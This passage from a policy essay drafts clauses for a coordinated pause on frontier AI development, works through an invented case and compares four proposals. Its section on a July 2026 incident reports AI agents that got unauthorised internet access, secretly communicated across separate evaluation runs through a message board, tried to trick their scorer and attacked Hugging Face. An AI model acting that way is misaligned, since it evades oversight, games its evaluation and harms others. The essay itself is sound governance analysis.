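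> Clause 6 (interim hold). If there is a credible sign of a trigger, the supervisor's team or the developer's staff on duty may immediately stop the affected work for up to three days. The board may extend the hold until it decides. The developer may not punish an employee who orders a hold in good faith.

Toyota lets any assembly-line worker stop the whole factory by pulling a cord, and nobody may punish the worker for it. The same protection matters here because the first person to notice a problem may be junior. If work could stop only after the board decided, the company would avoid many short, needless interruptions, but dangerous work could continue for ten days.

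> Clause 7 (what stops). During a hold or a pause, the developer stops training, using and releasing the model, and stops any other work on systems the model may have reached. The developer may still study, contain and repair the model in isolation, using at most 5 percent of the computing power it had assigned to the model. Unrelated products stay on sale.

A complete stop would be easier to verify, since the chips would be idle, but nobody would find out what had gone wrong. If repairs are allowed, though, some of them will make the model more capable. *Coordinated Pausing* also warns that developers limited to small models during a pause could keep refining their methods, then combine the improvements into a sudden jump when they get their computers back. The 5 percent limit slows this but doesn't prevent it. The paper also advises developers not to promise release dates, which seems wise,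 since a company that has promised one will resist a pause more strongly.

> Clause 8 (notice). Within a day of a hold, the supervisor tells the other signatories and the government the suspected danger and how to test for it. The supervisor does not share prices or release plans. Within 14 days, each signatory's most capable model takes the same test, and its developer pauses only if that model also meets a trigger. The supervisor announces every pause publicly.

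*Coordinated Pausing* proposes stopping rivals' similar models without waiting for a retest. This would protect the public sooner, but it would also stop some harmless models and add to the antitrust risk. The milder rule here waits for the retest, which could leave a dangerous rival model running for two more weeks. An auditor would need each developer's permission to warn the others, and the paper suggests making that permission a standard term of the audit contract, as it is here.

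> Clause 9 (restart). Work restarts when the developer has explained the cause, the supervisor has confirmed the repair, and outside attackers have failed to defeat the safeguards in 300 attempts, each a full day's work. Approval to restart lasts only until the model reaches a higher score that the supervisor sets in advance.

If each attempt had a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So after 300 failures, the supervisor can be fairly confident that the true success rate is below 1 percent, at least for attackers as skilled as these. A fixed waiting period would take less work and be more predictable, but it would end whether or not anyone had fixed the problem. The requirement to explain the cause could in theory keep a pause going forever, because developers rarely understand everything a model does. Rosenbacke and colleagues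 propose letting a review end with some uncertainties if someone explicitly accepts them, and the supervisor would need the same freedom.

> Clause 10 (appeal and override). The developer may appeal within seven days to three experts whom both sides chose in advance. They rule within ten days, and the pause stays in force meanwhile. Only these experts may let work proceed despite a trigger, and they publish their names and reasons.

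An override might be justified if, for example, people needed the model to defend against a cyberattack already under way. The developer's own board could make that judgement sooner, but a stop that the company can cancel doesn't bind it. Courts have more authority than three experts and more experience with disputes of this size, but the model might no longer be useful by the time a court ruled.

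> Clause 11 (penalties). A developer that keeps working during a hold or a pause forfeits a deposit equal to 5 percent of its annual revenue. It must also delete any model weights it produced in that time.

A company with $40 billion in revenue would have to deposit $2 billion. A small fixed fine would burden honest companies less, but a rich company could pay it and carry on, which is why *Coordinated Pausing* recommends tying penalties to revenue. The duty to delete weights takes away most of what a company could gain by cheating, though not what its engineers have learned. The FTC has set some precedent for this duty by making companies delete models built from improperly obtained data.

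> Clause 12 (changes and withdrawal). The supervisor may replace test tasks at any time. It may lower a threshold with 90 days' notice, but may raise one only if the appeal experts agree. A developer may withdraw with a year's notice but remains bound by any pause already in force. Interim holds of up to ten days bind a developer as soon as it signs. Longer pauses bind it once the signatories control two-thirds of the computing power used for frontier training.

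Anthropic's board can change the company's own policy after consulting its trust. This lets the company correct mistakes quickly, but also lets it relax a promise just before keeping it would become a burden. If thresholds are easier to lower than to raise, they may instead become too strict over time. The two-thirds rule protects the first company to sign, but a court could treat it as evidence of an unlawful agreement.

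### An invented case

Suppose Alpha and Beta, the two companies in the earlier example, have both signed, and the longer pauses are in force. Alpha is training a new model, and the supervisor has not yet approved its safeguards.

| Day | Date in 2027 | What happens | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | The model completes 76 of 200 cyberattack tasks, or 38 percent, with a margin of 31 to 45 percent. The supervisor's team stops its training and use. | 2, 3, 6 |
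| 1 | 2 March | The supervisor warns Beta and the government. | 8 |
| 3 | 4 March | The board extends the hold. | 6 |
| 4 | 5 March | Alpha disputes the finding. It points out that 38 is less than 40, and says the model had seen published solutions to 20 of the tasks. | 3 |
| 10 | 11 March | The board votes 4 to 1 that the margin includes 40 percent, and the pause begins. | 3, 4 |
| 14 | 15 March | Alpha appeals. | 10 |
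| 15 | 16 March | Beta's model completes 36 of the 200 tasks, or 18 percent, with a margin of 13 to 23 percent. Beta carries on. | 8 |
| 24 | 25 March | The appeal experts discard the 20 tasks, 14 of which the model had completed. Its score falls to 62 out of 180, or 34 percent, but the margin is now 28 to 41 percent, so the pause stands. Alpha asks for a longer test. | 3, 10 |
| 38 | 8 April | The model completes 440 of 1,000 new tasks, or 44 percent, with a margin of 41 to 47 percent. | 3 |
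| 52 | 22 April | Alpha finishes its new safeguards and an account of what went wrong. | 9 |
| 80 | 20 May | Fifteen attackers have worked for 20 business days without success. The supervisor approves the model up to a score of 60 percent. | 9 |
| 81 | 21 May | Training restarts. | 9 |

Alpha was right about the 20 faulty tasks but still lost its appeal, because a test with fewer tasks has a wider margin. For a score p on n tasks, the margin is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side. The longer test was useful because more tasks narrow the margin. If the model had completed 340 of the 1,000 tasks, the margin would have run from 31 to 37 percent, and the pause would have ended on day 38, with Alpha having lost more than five weeks to a false alarm.

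The first test had underestimated the model. The outcome depended on the clause on inconclusive evidence. If the supervisor had been required to prove the danger, Alpha could have continued with a score of 38 percent, and nobody would have had much reason to run the longer test.

Alpha also made its own pause longer by waiting until after the second test to start building the safeguards, which took two weeks. If it had started on day 0, the attackers could have begun on day 15 and training could have restarted on day 43. A developer that had its safeguards approved before the first test wouldn't have had to pause at all.

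### The July 2026 incident

A trigger based only on scores would have been little use against the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were trying to trick the program that scored them. But the unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's staff noticed in May meets the second half of clause 2. If someone had recognised the access as a trigger, work would have stopped at least five weeks before the main attack began.

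This is also where the clauses would most likely have failed. The engineers saw the traffic but took it for a routine network fault, so they had no reason to order a hold. A supervisor with its own logs might have done better, but it would have had to pick this traffic out of all the ordinary failures in a large company's tests.

The hold would more likely have come on 27 June, when staff traced an alert to the agents' message board but let the evaluation continue. Under the clauses, any doubt about whether the agents had broken out would have been a reason to stop. The board's ten days would have run until 7 July, the day OpenAI resumed its evaluations, and the main attack began the next day.

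OpenAI would also have had to satisfy the restart clause before resuming. Wiping the message board didn't explain why the agents had built it. An honest attempt to explain this would probably have taken longer than ten days, because even after an attack on another company, OpenAI took until 20 July to discover its agents' role in it.

Clause 7 might also have failed. It extends a stop to every system the model may have reached, because OpenAI could have treated the alert as a problem with one evaluation and stopped only that one. The agents were communicating across runs that were supposed to be separate, so those in the other runs would have carried on. But in June nobody knew how far the agents had got, so the supervisor might have stopped too few systems.

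### Four proposals checked against the clauses

In the table below, "specified" means someone could apply a rule without adding anything important. "Partly" means the proposal addresses the point but leaves out something necessary.

No proposal fully specifies the trigger. *Coordinated Pausing* calls the danger threshold one of the most important and difficult parts of its scheme, and deliberately leaves it to others. Rosenbacke and colleagues likewise list the rules a contract would still need, since for now they ask developers only to publish who holds which powers. A gap in either paper is therefore less of a failing than a gap in a policy a company already uses.

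Anthropic's policy is clearest about who may change it. The company also wrote a separate, supplementary framework. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that this framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

The column on Amodei covers his five principles from November, not Anthropic's more detailed framework from June. He wants government blocks to follow a "well-defined administrative process" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), but that process is still to be defined. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the testing and auditing would have any "teeth", and the principles as reported include no penalty for a company that ignores a block.

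| Clause | *Coordinated Pausing* | Anthropic's current policy | Amodei's five principles | *Who Can Say No?* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Coverage | Partly: frontier models, without a measurable cut-off | Specified: Anthropic's "highly capable" models | Partly: companies at or near the frontier | Partly: thresholds not set |
| 2. Trigger | Partly: a failed test, but no score | Partly: depends on evidence about rivals | Partly: "unacceptable risk" | Partly: unfinished checks; evidence for a stop left open |
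| 3. Inconclusive evidence | Partly: if auditors disagree, the failed test prevails | Partly: no duty to delay without evidence about rivals | Partly: the waiting period needs no finding, but a block does | Partly: the next step waits for agreed checks |
| 4. Decision | Partly: auditor or regulator, with no deadline | Partly: two officers, with no rule if they disagree | Partly: the government, by a process still to be defined | Partly: three levels, with time limits not set |
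| 5. Access | Partly: documents, interviews and meetings are options | Partly: insiders decide, and outsiders may review reports | Partly: employee-like for evaluators, less clear for the government | Specified: employee access and raw logs |
| 6. Interim hold | Partly: a pause follows a failed test, but not a suspicion | Absent | Partly: a 60 to 90 day wait, for AI research only | Partly: an emergency stop of unstated length |
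| 7. What stops | Partly: "similar" models undefined | Partly: development and deployment, without detail | Partly: release, training and internal use, without detail | Partly: three actions, with no rule for safety work |
| 8. Notice | Specified: the auditor warns other developers | Partly: public risk reports | Partly: disclosure of serious incidents | Specified: a public statement when a stop occurs |
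| 9. Restart | Partly: a safety threshold, not set | Partly: a "strong argument", or the loss of a significant lead | Partly: a safety standard, not yet written | Partly: a completion rule, with its contents left open |
| 10. Appeal and override | Partly: an arbitrator, but no rule on overrides | Partly: a second approval in one case | Partly: a defined process, not yet described | Partly: both named, without a procedure |
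| 11. Penalties | Partly: fines, without amounts | Absent | Absent | Partly: loss of funding, insurance and computing power |
| 12. Changes and withdrawal | Absent | Specified: the board decides after consulting the trust | Absent | Absent: left to a future contract |
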